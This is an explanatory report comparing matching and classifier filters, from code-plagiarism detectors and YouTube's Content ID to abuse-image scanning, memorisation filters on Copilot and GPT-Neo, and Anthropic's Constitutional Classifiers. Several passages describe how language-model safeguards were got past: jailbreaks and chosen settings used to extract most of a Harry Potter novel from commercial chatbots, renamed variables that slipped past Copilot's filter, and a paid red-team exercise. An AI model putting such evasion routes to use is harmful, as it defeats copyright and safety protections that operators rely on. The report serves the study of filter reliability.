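Devore-McDonald and Berger themselves suggested compiling all the programs and having MOSS compare the results, because an optimising compiler deletes code that does nothing. This undid Mossad's changes in all three assignments. But compilers also add standard sequences of instructions to every program, which causes false matches. The teacher also has to trace each match back to the source code, and the method only works for languages with a suitable compiler.

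Sağlam and Schmid tested two defences that work inside JPlag. They had helped to develop both, so the evaluation was not independent. Token sequence normalisation targets inserted and reordered statements. Before JPlag compares programs, it works out which statements depend on which others, removes those that have no effect and puts the rest in a standard order. Subsequence match merging targets any disguise that breaks up matches. After the comparison, it joins neighbouring matches into one if the gap between them is small.

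The test covered six university assignments, four in Java and two in C++. The researchers disguised copies by inserting useless code, by refactoring (changing a program's structure while keeping its behaviour), or by asking OpenAI's GPT-4 to rewrite the program. The refactoring tool worked only on Java. The table gives the median similarity, in percent, for a tic-tac-toe programming assignment with 626 student solutions.

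| Pair of programs | Plain JPlag | With normalisation | With merging | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and copy with inserted code | 5.3 | 99.5 | 22.4 | 99.5 |
| Original and refactored copy | 13.9 | 13.1 | 25.5 | 25.3 |
| Original and GPT-4 rewrite | 28.2 | 28.0 | 39.0 | 38.1 |
| Two unrelated student programs | 6.1 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 |

When the detector had no defence, a copy with inserted code resembled its original slightly less than two unrelated programs resembled each other. Inserting code cut the median similarity to between 5 and 20 percent across the six assignments.

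Normalisation restored it to between 97 and 100 percent for the Java programs. It reached only 39 and 43 percent for the C++ programs, but adding merging raised both figures to about 74 percent. The researchers used Mossad on the C++ programs and a different insertion tool on the Java ones, so the weaker result may come from the language, the tool or both. Normalisation did nothing useful against refactoring in any assignment.

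Merging helped against every kind of disguise, but less than normalisation helped against inserted code. Teachers rely on the gap between the scores of copies and those of unrelated programs. Merging widened the median gap by 5 to 32 percentage points for inserted code, by 6 to 22 for refactoring, and by anywhere from less than 1 to 18 for GPT-4 rewrites. Normalisation widened it by 78 to 94 points for Java programs with inserted code.

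### When the disguise adapts to the defence

In these tests the researchers made the disguised copies first and then switched the defences on. They also ran Mossad against the improved JPlag on ten programs from each C++ assignment, letting Mossad insert code until the similarity score with the defences on fell to 25 percent.

Mossad still reached its target, but it took longer and produced longer programs. Against plain JPlag, the median time was 24 minutes for one assignment and 48 for the other. With both defences on, the medians rose to 110 and 190 minutes, and the slowest run took more than six hours. Programs roughly doubled in length against plain JPlag, while the typical program became more than four times as long as the original against the defended version.

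Sağlam and Schmid conclude that disguising a program this way is again more tedious than doing the assignment. The extra hours of computing time are weak support for that, because a student can leave a computer running overnight. The extra length is a better deterrent, since a grader would notice a program four times as long as everyone else's. But the experiment only allowed disguise by insertion, and a student who refactored the code instead would avoid that deterrent.

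### The effect on honest students

A defence that raises the similarity scores of disguised copies may also raise those of unrelated programs. Normalisation changed the median similarity of unrelated pairs by only −1.2 to +0.3 points. Merging raised it by 0.8 to 6.6 points, and using both defences raised it by 0.9 to 6.8 points. Sağlam and Schmid consider these effects too small to matter in practice.

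That is reasonable for typical pairs, but false accusations come from the most similar unrelated pairs, which have little effect on the median. The tic-tac-toe assignment alone produced nearly 190,000 pairs of unrelated programs. If merging pushed one pair in a thousand to the top of the list, a teacher would have about 190 extra pairs to examine.

### Nocte and the refactored copies

Refactoring could still hide copied code, so Maisch and colleagues, who include Sağlam and Schmid, built a tool called Nocte to counter it. Nocte converts each program into a code property graph, which combines its syntax tree with the order in which its parts run and how they depend on each other. It then applies 14 transformations that bring equivalent structures into the same form. For example, it turns every `for` loop into a `while` loop, removes empty methods, and replaces a variable that the program uses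 only once with the value itself. It also deletes code that has no effect and sorts the remaining statements. Finally, it converts the graph back into a list of tokens, which is identical for the two versions of `printRoots`, and JPlag compares the lists as usual.

On the four Java assignments, Nocte separated refactored copies from unrelated programs by 76 to 92 points at the median, compared with 23 to 39 points for merging. For copies with inserted code, Nocte and normalisation both achieved separations of 80 to 99 points. Processing a set of 407 large programs took under ten minutes on a laptop.

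The refactoring test favoured Nocte because it used only refactorings that Nocte's transformations can reverse. A separate program applied them in combination and at random places, so the test does show that Nocte can reverse many changes at once. It does not show how well Nocte handles refactorings that nobody anticipated, and Maisch and colleagues acknowledge that such disguises may still work. They designed the transformations for Java and expect other languages to need their own. Nocte also relies on the copy behaving exactly like the original, so it may not undo a disguise that slightly changes the program's behaviour.

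Nocte also raised the scores of honest work more than the earlier defences did. Maisch and colleagues measured this with Cliff's delta, which is 0 if two sets of scores are equally high and 1 if every score in one set exceeds every score in the other. For unrelated programs in the two largest assignments, the delta was 0.23 and 0.24 with Nocte, compared with 0.05 and 0.07 with merging. At a delta of 0.24, a random unrelated pair scored with Nocte has about a 62 percent chance of scoring higher than a random unrelated pair scored without it. Some increase is hard to avoid, because removing differences between a copy and its original also removes some of the differences between two students' own programs.

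### Language models as a disguise

GPT-4 was the least reliable of the three disguises, and the defences countered it least. The median similarity of its rewrites ranged from 20 percent in one assignment to 67 percent in another. In one C++ assignment, merging widened the gap between copies and unrelated programs by only half a point, and using both defences narrowed it. Nocte made almost no difference to GPT-4 rewrites in any assignment where Maisch and colleagues tried it.

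They examined the rewrites to find out why. GPT-4 had changed loops, which further transformations could reverse, but it had also chosen different algorithms and replaced code with calls to library functions. No list of small equivalences covers these last two kinds of change, and the same request can produce different changes each time.

Sağlam and Schmid made more than 50 attempts to get working rewrites of three programs, each over 300 lines long, from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and failed. Newer models can rewrite far longer programs and test the result, so a student today could probably get lower similarity scores than those from GPT-4.

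Two solutions that honest students wrote independently are Type 4 clones of each other, so a plagiarism detector that caught every reimplementation would accuse most of the class. Sağlam and Schmid doubt that detectors should target reimplementations. A safety filter doesn't have quite the same problem, because its operator wants to block instructions for a weapon no matter who first wrote them. But the filter has to recognise those instructions in any wording, and no defence in these studies came close to doing the equivalent for code.

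When developers knew a disguise and could write rules to reverse it, they usually nearly eliminated its effect, at least in Java. The general defence worked even on disguises that nobody had designed it for, but it recovered much less. Sağlam and Schmid recommend using both, with the specific rules for common disguises and the general method for new ones. The specific rules need continual updating because each covers only what its developers have already thought of.

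### Ranked lists and human judgement

Calculating a miss rate or a false positive rate from the similarity scores above requires a threshold, and Sağlam and Schmid refuse to set one. They argue that no single threshold suits every assignment, and that researchers who pick one after seeing the results can make almost any method look good.

Their own data support the first point. With plain JPlag, the median similarity of unrelated programs was 0 percent in one Java assignment and about 16 percent in another, so a pair that scored 20 percent would stand out in the first but not in the second. They therefore report the gap between copies and unrelated programs. This is a fair way to compare defences, but it does not show how many students a teacher would miss or wrongly suspect.

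Teachers can work without a threshold because they have a ranked list and time to read it. Sağlam and Schmid tried this with 50 tic-tac-toe programs that GPT-4 had written from the assignment description alone. These resembled each other more than the students' programs did. With both defences on, a teacher who read the 158 most similar pairs, out of about 220,000, would have seen 90 percent of the generated programs. Finding all 50 would have taken 711 pairs. An output filter has to decide about each answer within seconds, usually with no person involved, so it needs a threshold, and any threshold will produce some errors.

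The people who built these detectors also leave the verdict to a person, because a high score does not prove copying. Schleimer and colleagues wrote in 2003 that false positives "appear to be non-existent" in MOSS, but they meant that the matching passages really did match, not that a student had copied them. Devore-McDonald and Berger checked five pairs of student programs that JPlag had scored as 100 percent similar. In about half of them, the two students had used different algorithms and had not clearly copied.

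## How often do systems that match uploaded content make mistakes?

Large platforms compare uploads with lists of known files, such as songs, films and images of child abuse. There are too many uploads for people to review the way a teacher reviews a ranked list of similar programs, so software acts on most matches without waiting for a person. Some platforms publish figures on disputes and reversals, but few of these are error rates in the usual sense.

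### Exact and perceptual hashes

The strictest way to recognise a file is with an exact hash. A function such as MD5 turns the file into a short string of characters, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. Two files match only if their strings are identical. Accidental false matches practically never happen, but saving a photo again at lower quality prevents a match.

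A perceptual hash describes what an image looks like, so similar images get similar hashes. The table shows a simplified version, in which the software shrinks each picture to a grid of nine brightness values, then writes 1 for each value above the median and 0 for the rest.

| Picture | Brightness values, row by row | Hash | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 200 30, 20 220 40, 15 210 34 | 010 011 010 | – |
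| Brightened copy | 30 220 50, 40 240 60, 35 230 54 | 010 011 010 | 0 |
| Compressed copy | 12 198 37, 19 221 35, 15 209 34 | 011 010 010 | 2 |
| Unrelated picture | 220 230 210, 120 130 110, 20 30 10 | 111 010 000 | 4 |

A threshold of two bits would match both copies and reject the unrelated picture. Facebook's PDQ hash works similarly but has 256 bits, which describe coarse patterns of light and dark. Two unrelated images differ in about half of those bits on average. *Comparing hashes*, a guide to the imghash programming library, classes images that differ by up to 10 bits as very likely duplicates and those that differ by up to 31 as possibly similar.

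Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the most widely used tool for finding known abuse images. Its hash is 144 bytes long, and systems compare two hashes by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers (Steinebach, 2024, *Efficient Hash Lookup for PhotoDNA*). In *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, Steinebach (2024) found that the hash withstands common processing such as compression, though not every kind of edit. He did not recommend a threshold for how close two hashes must be to count as a match, because he considers that the operator's decision.

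According to earlier work cited in *PHASER*, a study of perceptual hashing in forensics, a false positive rate of 1 percent is too high for investigators. At that rate, a disk holding a million innocent photos would produce 10,000 false matches. Academic tests, including *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), have also found perceptual hashes easy to evade.

Audio and video fingerprinting applies the same idea to recordings. The software describes each short stretch of sound or film, then looks for a similar sequence in a reference file, so it can find a short clip inside an hour-long video. YouTube has not published the threshold for its system, Content ID.

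### What disputes say about Content ID

Record labels, film studios and other approved rightsholders give YouTube reference files, from which YouTube makes the fingerprints. When an upload matches one, Content ID places a claim on the video. Depending on what the rightsholder chose in advance, it then blocks the video, sends its advertising revenue to the rightsholder or only tracks how many people watch it.

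TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* summarises YouTube's latest transparency report. Rightsholders made 2,502,941,368 claims through Content ID in 2025, nearly all of them automatic. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of these, or 0.51 percent, and won 67.42 percent of the disputes. They therefore successfully disputed about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35 percent of the total.

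The 0.51 percent is a share of claims, so it is not a false positive rate, which would be a share of lawful uploads. Calculating that rate would require the number of lawful uploads that Content ID scanned and the number of those that it claimed, and the dispute figures include neither. At most, they could give some indication of precision.

Disputes are a poor guide to precision too, because many uploaders with a good case never dispute a claim. In 2025, rightsholders chose to take the video's revenue in over 90 percent of claims, which leaves the video online, so an uploader who wasn't earning money from it has little reason to object. Disputing is also risky, because the rightsholder can respond with a legal removal request, which may put a copyright strike on the uploader's account.

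YouTube reports that uploaders lost about 1.4 million disputes in the second half of 2023 and appealed only 6 percent of them. Of all appeals over claims from that period, some of which came from uploaders who had skipped the dispute stage, 54 percent succeeded. Uploaders who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who gave up, but some of those who gave up would presumably have won too.

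The 0.51 percent of claims that uploaders dispute is not a safe minimum for the share that are mistaken, because uploaders also dispute valid claims. Even the 0.35 percent that uploaders win is not a firm minimum, because YouTube does not decide who is right. An uploader wins if the rightsholder releases the claim or fails to respond within 30 days, so a record label that ignores a dispute over a valid claim adds to the uploaders' wins.

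The published figures are compatible with very different error rates. If uploaders successfully disputed every mistaken claim, and a third of the successful disputes were over valid claims, then 0.23 percent of claims were mistaken. If every successful dispute was over a mistaken claim, but only one mistaken claim in 20 was successfully disputed, then 6.9 percent were mistaken.

### Correct matches that lead to wrong claims

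Content ID can match a recording correctly and still make a wrong claim. YouTube describes a case in which a news channel submitted public-domain footage of a Mars rover as a reference file. Content ID correctly matched it to videos on other channels, including NASA's, and made claims against them even though the news channel did not own the footage.

A similar problem arises when a talk show submits a whole episode that includes a clip from a guest's new film. Content ID may then claim the filmmaker's own upload. In other cases the rightsholder does own the material, but the uploader has a licence or is quoting it lawfully in a review. A better fingerprint would not prevent these mistakes, because the sound and picture don't show whether someone has a licence. It could even lead to more wrongful claims by finding more copies of the Mars footage.

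A wrong decision about one reference file can affect thousands of videos, whereas a chance resemblance between two recordings usually affects only one video.

An audit by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune*, gives a much better idea of both kinds of error than the disputes do. They privately uploaded several thousand videos and compared Content ID's claims with those it should have made. It claimed 45 percent of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45 percent of those it should have claimed.

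The researchers chose the recordings, so neither figure applies to YouTube as a whole. Unlike the dispute rate, though, both have the right denominator. Bechtold and colleagues consider the matching technology advanced and blame most of the errors on the rules around it. They attribute the wrongful claims to copyright trolls, who claim music they have no right to claim. Content ID also failed to account for differences in copyright between countries.

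The misses have a similar explanation. If nobody has submitted a reference file for a song, an upload of it has nothing to match. YouTube restricts access to Content ID, and the major labels make better use of it than independent ones do. Opening it to everyone would probably reduce the misses but also bring in more bad reference files, since YouTube judged more than 6 percent of the requests made through its public removal form in 2025 to be likely false claims of ownership.

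A safety filter can make the same kind of mistake. It may correctly detect that an answer describes how a nerve agent affects the body, but still be wrong to block it if the reader is a doctor treating a patient.

### The Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. Facebook's deputy general counsel wrote in *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) that people viewed the live broadcast fewer than 200 times and that nobody reported it while it was running. A matching system could not have stopped the broadcast, because there was no earlier copy to match.

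The first report from a user came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Before Facebook learned of the video, someone had posted a link to a copy on another site. Facebook removed the original and hashed it so that its systems could find copies. In the first 24 hours it removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack, blocking more than 1.2 million of them at upload.

Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* quotes Facebook's figure of approximately 300,000 for the copies of the video that it removed after they had passed the upload check. These were about 20 percent of all the copies Facebook removed.

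That share may overstate how often the matching failed, because some copies may have gone online before Facebook had hashed the video or that particular version of it. But it also leaves out every copy that Facebook had not found by the end of the day. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reported copies still on the site a year later. If Facebook had missed another 100,000 copies on the first day, the share that passed the check would have been 25 percent.

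Many of the copies were not identical to the original. Facebook had trouble detecting screen recordings and some other versions, so it added systems that matched the sound. It also shared more than 800 visually distinct videos related to the attack with other companies through a common database. We can't tell from this count how many people were trying to evade detection, since filming a screen with a phone changes the picture even when that isn't the aim. Facebook could add a version to its list only after finding it, just as the specific defences against disguised code covered only the disguises that their developers had thought of.

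### Error rates in the search for abuse material

From 2021, a temporary EU law let email and messaging companies voluntarily scan for child abuse material if they reported their errors. The law expired on 3 April 2026 with no replacement in force, according to The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026). The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) contains the companies' figures for 2023 and 2024.

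| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Files flagged by hash matching that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Files restored after an appeal, as a share of all files acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Successful appeals against account restrictions |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases in which moderators took no action |
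| Microsoft | – | – | No figure, because the company had too little data |

Google's and Yubo's figures are shares of flagged items, so they measure precision, while Meta's and LinkedIn's depend on users appealing. None of these is a false positive rate as researchers use the term. No company gave a miss rate, which would require checking files the software had not flagged.

Of the 1,834 files that Google flagged in 2024 because they matched known files, only 10 were flagged by mistake. Yubo, a social app, had a much higher error rate when looking for abuse images that are not on any list and messages in which adults groom children. The companies and their users differ, so the comparison is rough, but recognising new material seems to produce many more false alarms than recognising known material. Output filters for dangerous instructions mostly have to recognise new material.

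Meta's figures are harder to interpret. The next table adds figures for 2022 from the earlier edition, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023).

| Year | Files acted on | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6.6 million | 0.4% | 12.8% | 0.06% |
| 2023 | 3.6 million | 7.1% | 4.6% | 0.32% |
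| 2024 | 1.5 million | 5.1% | 2.3% | 0.12% |

The error rate rose more than fivefold between 2022 and 2023, but Meta's software did not necessarily get worse, because users also appealed a far larger share of decisions. A smaller share of those appeals succeeded. The European Commission warned in 2023 that a decision reversed on appeal is not necessarily a false positive.

LinkedIn's figures for the second half of 2021 show how much the choice of measure matters. The company scanned 8 million images and videos from the EU. Human reviewers looked at 75 files as possible abuse material and confirmed 31. If the software had flagged all 75, LinkedIn had three very different error rates:

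- **Appeals:** 0 percent, because no user appealed.
- **Share of flags that were wrong:** 59 percent, or 44 out of 75.
- **False positive rate:** about 0.0006 percent, or one permitted file in 180,000.

The last two rates differ so much because very few of the scanned files were abuse material. Of the 31 confirmed files, 25 were new to the databases, so LinkedIn was doing more than matching known files.

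### Disputed accuracy claims

The European Commission, citing 2019 testimony to the US Congress, puts PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, but does not specify whether that means images or comparisons between two hashes. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024. If the rate applies to images, a system checking that many a year would produce at most about one false match every five years. If it applies to comparisons, and the list contained a million hashes, there could be up to about 190,000 false matches a year.

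The Commission also repeats a claim that a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, can be set to 99 percent precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". The second figure doesn't follow from the first, and both can be true only if at least 9 percent of the files tested are abuse material, a far higher share than in ordinary messages.

Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against message scanning, thinks the companies' figures are far too low. In *Chat control evaluation report*, he puts the real error rate at 50 to 75 percent, citing the German police and a former EU commissioner. He does not explain how they calculated it.

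The police may be counting reports they can't use, rather than incorrect matches. Even if the software matched an image correctly, the image may not be criminal under national law, or the report may not identify anyone. Companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. The European Commission notes that in 2022 the center classed 49 percent of reports as containing enough information for an investigation. The others lacked details or concerned images that people had already reported many times. The police could therefore be unable to act on half of the reports even if the matching error rate is near 1 percent.

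Breyer's argument about the evidence as a whole is stronger. He quotes the Commission's own conclusion that its data are "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the scanning is proportionate. The companies' error rates can't settle that question, because the companies use different methods and the rates don't measure misses.

### Copied and paraphrased text

Universities use text-matching software to compare essays with web pages, publications and other students' work. Many of these tools look for runs of words that two texts share, so they have the same weakness as MOSS and JPlag. Changing a few words can remove most of the matches, and a full paraphrase may leave none.

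Foltýnek and colleagues tested 15 plagiarism detection tools in *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection* (2020), using documents in eight languages. The tools were better at finding copied passages than paraphrased ones. They missed some plagiarism and sometimes flagged original text.

The Mars rover problem also occurs in text matching. A tool may correctly find a passage from a published article in a student's essay, but the student may have put it in quotation marks and named the source. Foltýnek and colleagues therefore leave it to a person to decide whether the passage is plagiarized, as the code detectors' developers do with their matches.

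## Can a matching filter stop a model from repeating its training data?

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. When a passage appears in that text hundreds of times, the model may learn to reproduce it word for word, which researchers call memorisation. The passage may be under copyright or contain private information. One remedy is an output filter that compares what the model writes with the training text. Such a filter is a clone detector, and its task is easier than that of most safety filters because every copy it looks for has an original to compare it with.

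### Copilot's filter

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant trained on billions of lines of public code, suggests code as the programmer types. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an option, added that June, to block suggestions that match public code for 150 characters or more, ignoring whitespace. The first version of the `total` function in the section on clones has 45 characters without whitespace, so it would be too short to match on its own.

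The filter now checks each suggestion and the code around it against an index of all public repositories on GitHub. In 2023 GitHub said it had 10 to 20 milliseconds for this search. Users choose between two settings. On "Block", Copilot hides a suggestion if GitHub finds "a match, or a near match", but the company has not published its exact matching method. On "Allow", Copilot shows the suggestion, and GitHub lists the files that contain the matching code and any licences it found. Copilot's chat window shows a link to this list with the answer. For code suggested during typing, the programmer has to open a log to see the list.

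GitHub refreshes the index only every few months and leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. Copilot does not recheck a suggestion after a programmer edits it. The Block setting also has no effect in some Copilot products, including the coding agent, which does whole programming tasks by itself. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent leaves matching code in place even when the user has chosen Block, and only highlights it in the session log.

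### How often Copilot recited code

GitHub studied the problem in 2021, when nearly 300 of its employees were testing an early version of Copilot. Software searched the Python suggestions Copilot gave them for long sequences that also appeared in the training code. It counted every name, bracket and punctuation mark as a "word" and flagged overlaps of at least 60 words, or about six lines of code. A person then sorted the results.

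| Stage | Suggestions left |
|---|---|
| All Python suggestions | 453,780 |
| Flagged by the software | 473 |
| After removing near-repeats of other flagged suggestions | 185 |
| After removing repetitive text, standard lists and code that most people write the same way | 41 |

The 41 recitations amount to one for every ten weeks a programmer used Copilot. All came from code that appeared in at least ten files, and 35 came from code in more than a hundred. If only recitations count as correct flags, the software's precision was about 17 percent, counting repeats. Most of the other flags were real matches, but to things like lists of prime numbers.

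These employees were doing ordinary work, so the study is weak evidence about people who try to extract memorised code. Its count also omits recitations that the software failed to recognise, and GitHub conceded that some copies with an obvious source were hard to detect. GitHub still reports that fewer than 1 percent of suggestions match public code, and that most matches occur in empty or nearly empty files, where Copilot has little context.

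### Blocking every exact match

Since GitHub's method is secret, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, built a stricter filter of their own. They tested it on GPT-Neo, a family of models whose training text, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public. Their method, MemFree decoding, works during generation:

1. Before anyone uses the model, list every run of ten tokens that appears at least ten times in the training text.
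2. When the model proposes its next token, check whether that token and the nine before it form a run on the list.
3. If they do, set the probability of that token to zero and let the model choose from the rest.
4. Repeat for the next token.

The list is stored as a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a run on the list but sometimes matches one that isn't. It takes up 1.6 gigabytes, and would have taken up 40.5 gigabytes if it had included runs that appear only once.

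In an earlier version of the paper, *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, the researchers gave the largest model the beginnings of passages from the Pile. The model continued more than 12,000 of them exactly without the filter, and four with it. Those four appeared fewer than ten times in the training text, so they were not on the list.

### One word in ten

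The opening of *Pride and Prejudice* shows what such a filter lets through. If a model has memorised the sentence and each word counts as one token, the first nine words pass. The tenth, "man", would complete a ten-word match, so the filter blocks it and the model might choose "gentleman" instead. The count then restarts, and the next nine words pass before the filter blocks "want".

| Version | Text |
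|---|---|
| Original | It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a single **man** in possession of a good fortune, must be in **want** of a wife. |
| Filtered | It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a single **gentleman** in possession of a good fortune, must be in **need** of a wife. |

The filter has worked perfectly, but anyone who knows the book would recognise the sentence. To count such cases, Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the shares of single words and of runs of two, three and four words that two texts have in common. For the two sentences above, these shares are 91, 82, 71 and 60 percent, and their geometric mean gives a BLEU score of 0.752. They counted an output as memorised if it scored above 0.75, so the filtered sentence would still count.

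Any filter with a minimum match length has this weakness, which Mossad exploited by inserting useless lines. With MemFree, nobody has to disguise the text, because the filter itself causes the changes. It blocks any token that would complete a match, and the model continues with the next most likely one. In one output, the filter blocked "Wildlife", so GPT-Neo wrote "Wildife" and carried on.

### How much still came out

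With MemFree on, the average BLEU score stayed near 0.6 for every model size. Without it, the average rose with model size, so the filter did make outputs less similar to the training text. But most 50-token outputs from the largest model needed fewer than five changes. Four scattered changes to an exact copy of a 50-word passage still leave a BLEU score of about 0.79.

Ippolito and colleagues also counted near copies from models with no filter. In the worst case, counting by BLEU gave twice as many memorised passages as exact matching, so a filter that rejected only exact copies of the whole passage would have missed half of them. They warn that a BLEU threshold can count too many passages or too few. Many of the near copies that got past MemFree were lists of numbers, which may matter less than a copied page of prose.

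They also tested Copilot with its filter set to block matches. When they gave it the undisguised beginnings of widely copied files, it sometimes continued them with different capitalization, small mistakes or different spacing, and the filter let these near copies through. The spacing was a surprise because GitHub had said the filter ignored whitespace. The researchers suspect Copilot had replaced tabs with spaces.

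Deliberate changes also got past the filter. Copilot's filter stopped it from completing a famous function from the video game *Quake* under its original name. When the researchers' prompt used French variable names, Copilot completed the function with French names and the filter did not block it. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the filter misses copied code.

The French version is roughly a Type 2 clone, which older clone detectors usually find. MemFree's guarantee covers only identical text, so it excludes even some Type 1 clones, because a different layout or an extra comment changes the tokens.

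A filter this strict also interferes with text that people wouldn't call copied. A run of ten tokens can be little more than the name of a law, such as the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974. Ippolito and colleagues found at least one run from the filter's list in more than 86 percent of the reference summaries in two test sets, one of US bills and one of scientific papers.

The Bloom filter's errors could explain much of that. It wrongly reports about 1 percent of runs as matches, and a summary of 200 tokens contains 191 runs of ten. Even if none were on the list, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − 0.99¹⁹¹, or about 85 percent. A false match usually changes only one token, which does little harm in ordinary prose but can make a name or a date wrong.

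### Near copies from newer models

More recent measurements also find many near copies that an exact comparison would miss. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, calculated how likely a model is to reproduce the rest of a training passage exactly, and how likely it is to reproduce it with a few tokens changed. They counted a passage as extractable if the probability was at least 1 in 1,000.

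For OLMo 2 32B, a model with public weights, 1.42 percent of the Wikipedia passages tested were extractable word for word. Including near copies, which have small changes, raised this to 2.57 percent, so an exact comparison would have missed about 45 percent of the extractable passages. Some passages had zero probability of being copied exactly but over 85 percent probability of being nearly copied. The method can underestimate near copying because it adds up the probabilities of only the most likely versions of each passage.

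Commercial chatbots have safeguards that OLMo lacks. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025, mostly on books that another model was known to have memorised. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter novel each model reproduced in a single run.

| Model | Share of the novel | Jailbreak needed |
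|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them. In most experiments with other books, the models reproduced 10 percent of the text or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published after the models were trained and extracted none of its text.

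Gemini had a safeguard against reciting copyrighted text. It cut off answers at first, but the researchers found settings that mostly avoided it. They also kept answers short because longer ones triggered filters. The companies combine filters with training the model to refuse, so the percentages describe whole systems and don't give a miss rate for any filter. All four models are also old now.

To count near copies, Ahmed and colleagues joined matching passages separated by small gaps, much as JPlag's match merging does, and kept only those with at least 100 matching words. An output filter could use the same method to catch copies with a word changed here and there. The method would be harder to run in a filter, though, because the researchers compared each output with one known book and had no tight time limit, while Copilot's filter has milliseconds to search all public code on GitHub.

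### How short a match can be

A filter could also catch more near copies by flagging shorter matches, but these often occur by chance. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they conclude that a model has memorised a text (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*).

Cooper, who also worked on the two studies above, was responding to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that retrained models could reproduce as much as 85 to 90 percent of a book. The paper counted matches as short as five words, anywhere in the book. The experiments also generated about 100 times as much text as the book contained, which made coincidental matches more likely. The prompts were detailed summaries of the book's own passages, so they may have supplied some of the wording. Without a control test, nobody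 can tell how much of the 85 to 90 percent was memorised. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, are genuine.

A filter can reasonably use a shorter minimum match length than a researcher would if a false match does little harm. That is usually true of MemFree, which changes one token. Copilot's filter discards the whole suggestion, so a very short minimum would make it much less useful.

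### What an exact filter is good for

Ippolito and colleagues conclude that exact matching gives a false sense of privacy, since an output with one changed word can pass the filter and still reveal someone's address. But Copilot's filter is meant only to keep long copies of other people's code out of customers' products. Exact copies are the easiest for a copyright owner to find and prove. Programmers doing ordinary work also have no reason to disguise what Copilot suggests, and in the 2021 study recitations were rare even without a filter.

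The filter also has a contractual purpose. GitHub promises to defend its business customers in court against copyright claims over unmodified suggestions if they have set the filter to Block. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires customers who use GitHub's products either to do the same or to meet further conditions if they choose to see matches instead of blocking them. A customer can benefit from this protection even if the filter misses near copies.

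A filter that blocks exact copies may still not prevent copyright infringement. One issue in copyright law is whether a copy could replace the original, and a novel with one word in ten changed still might. The law on memorisation is also unsettled. As of January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues counted two US judgments that training a language model can be fair use, within limits. Both judges noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works. A German court had ruled, in a case then under appeal, that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. An output filter cannot remove that text from the model.

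## How often does harmful output get past trained safety classifiers?

A trained safety classifier has no original to compare outputs with, so it has to judge an unfamiliar text by its resemblance to past examples. Published failure rates for these classifiers range from one serious flaw in 198,000 queries to nearly half of all harmful answers missed. Much of that range comes from researchers counting different things, though the classifiers also differ in quality.

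### From written rules to a threshold

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers, after the written rules (the "constitution") behind them. Sharma and colleagues describe how the company trains them:

1. Developers list permitted and restricted kinds of content. The permitted list for chemistry includes explaining the properties of household chemicals, and the restricted list includes purifying chemicals that the law controls.
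2. A language model without refusal training writes questions on every topic in the rules, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software translates and paraphrases these texts and wraps them in known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. The developers add ordinary harmless conversations and train a language model to tell harmful examples from harmless ones.
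5. They set the threshold.

The third step resembles retraining clone detectors on rewritten programs, and nobody knows in advance how well it will work on disguises that were not among the examples.

A classifier's flagging threshold has to be set separately because the training data look nothing like real traffic. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, describes an early version of the training set with about 70,000 prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons, which hardly any real users ask for. For their 2026 tests, Cunningham and colleagues therefore set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations.

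### The 2025 results

Sharma and colleagues first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering rewards of up to $15,000. The testers looked for a single strategy that would get the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of details that a full answer should contain.

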